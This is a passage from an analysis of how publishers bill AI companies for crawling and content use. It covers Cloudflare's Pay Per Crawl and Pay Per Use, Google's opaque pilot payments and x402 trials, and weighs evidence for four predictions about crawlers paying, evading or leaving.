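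Pay Per Use entered beta on 30 September. AI companies make offers, publishers accept or reject them, and the companies then report how often they used the content. Cloudflare handles billing and payments, according to its *Pay Per Use* (2026). AdExchanger's *Making AI Pay Its Way, With Cloudflare* says that the new system replaces Pay Per Crawl, though WotWP still described the older one as a working beta in December.

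Charging for use could earn a publisher something from each answer when OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI answers several customers from one stored copy, as Chen and colleagues observed them doing. A company that has agreed to pay for use also saves nothing by splitting its requests among many addresses, because its bill doesn't depend on who fetched the page.

However, it doesn't cover the cost of serving crawlers that produce no answers. Weiss and colleagues report that 52% of the crawler requests whose purpose Cloudflare could identify in June 2026 were for AI training. Those requests would add nothing to the bill unless "use" includes training. It also doesn't bring in companies that hide their crawlers. Lara Cohen, another Cloudflare executive, told AdExchanger that buyers "have to declare their crawler" to take part.

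It also requires publishers to trust a count they can't check. Under Pay Per Crawl, a site can compare its bill with its own server log. Under Pay Per Use, the buyer decides what qualifies as a use and counts the uses. In a separate pilot scheme, Google pays when a page "contributes significantly" to an AI answer, but not when it adds a link after writing the answer. Google doesn't publish its criteria, and participants see a monthly total without an explanation of how Google calculated it. One executive with knowledge of the programme called it "quite black box". Ceramic's reports are much more informative, since they show the main queries that led to a publisher's pages, the text displayed and the average ranking.

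A publisher could partly check the count by publishing facts that appear nowhere else, asking the AI service 1,000 questions about them as a customer, and comparing the answers with the number of uses the company reports. If 800 answers contain the facts but the company reports 600 uses, it has either missed 200 or defines use more narrowly than the publisher does. A dishonest publisher could use the same method to earn money by asking questions about its own pages, so buyers would need protection against false uses, as advertisers do against false clicks.

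### How the four predictions have fared

The pay, evade or leave model predicted that companies crawling under their own names would make nearly all the payments. In Pay Per Crawl they make all of them because nobody else can register, so their payments don't test the prediction. The minimum price also limits what the trial can test. It is $1 per thousand pages, more than three times the 30 cents a vendor might spend on bandwidth to fetch that many simple pages through home connections. A site owner couldn't, for example, offer anonymous vendors a price of 20 cents per thousand to find out whether they would pay it.

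x402 has no need for registration, so it could provide a better test. In the one-cent trial, the only payments in the first five weeks came from the owner's own agents. They used test tokens with no monetary value, so the price can't have put anyone else off. Other visitors probably lacked software that could pay, or had no interest in the article. Low demand on one small site says little about evasion, but it does show that a charge can fail to find buyers even when it costs them nothing.

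The second prediction was that billed requests would fall by more than total requests, because some crawlers would return in disguise. Stack Overflow's report is the only published evidence on this, and it fits both the prediction and complete deterrence equally well. The prediction remains untested until someone publishes measurements of undeclared traffic from before and after a charge.

Pay Per Crawl can't test the third prediction, that clients would cluster just below a free allowance, because it has no per-client allowance. Owners instead choose which pages are free. This is a sensible design, since a crawler can't get more free pages by pretending to be many crawlers.

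Some indirect evidence supports the fourth prediction, that sites which are harder to enter without permission can charge more. Neil Vogel, chief executive of People Inc., told investors in September 2026 that AI companies were negotiating because the publisher blocked almost everyone else through Cloudflare. However, Vogel was describing licensing deals and had an incentive to present the company's strategy as a success. The first sellers on Cloudflare's x402 product also fit the prediction. Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) names Ceramic.ai, the investors' network Stocktwits and Cloudflare's own AI service, which charge agents for data connections, software tools and the use of AI models. A seller can withhold these from anyone who hasn't paid, whereas any crawler that passes for a reader can get a public article.
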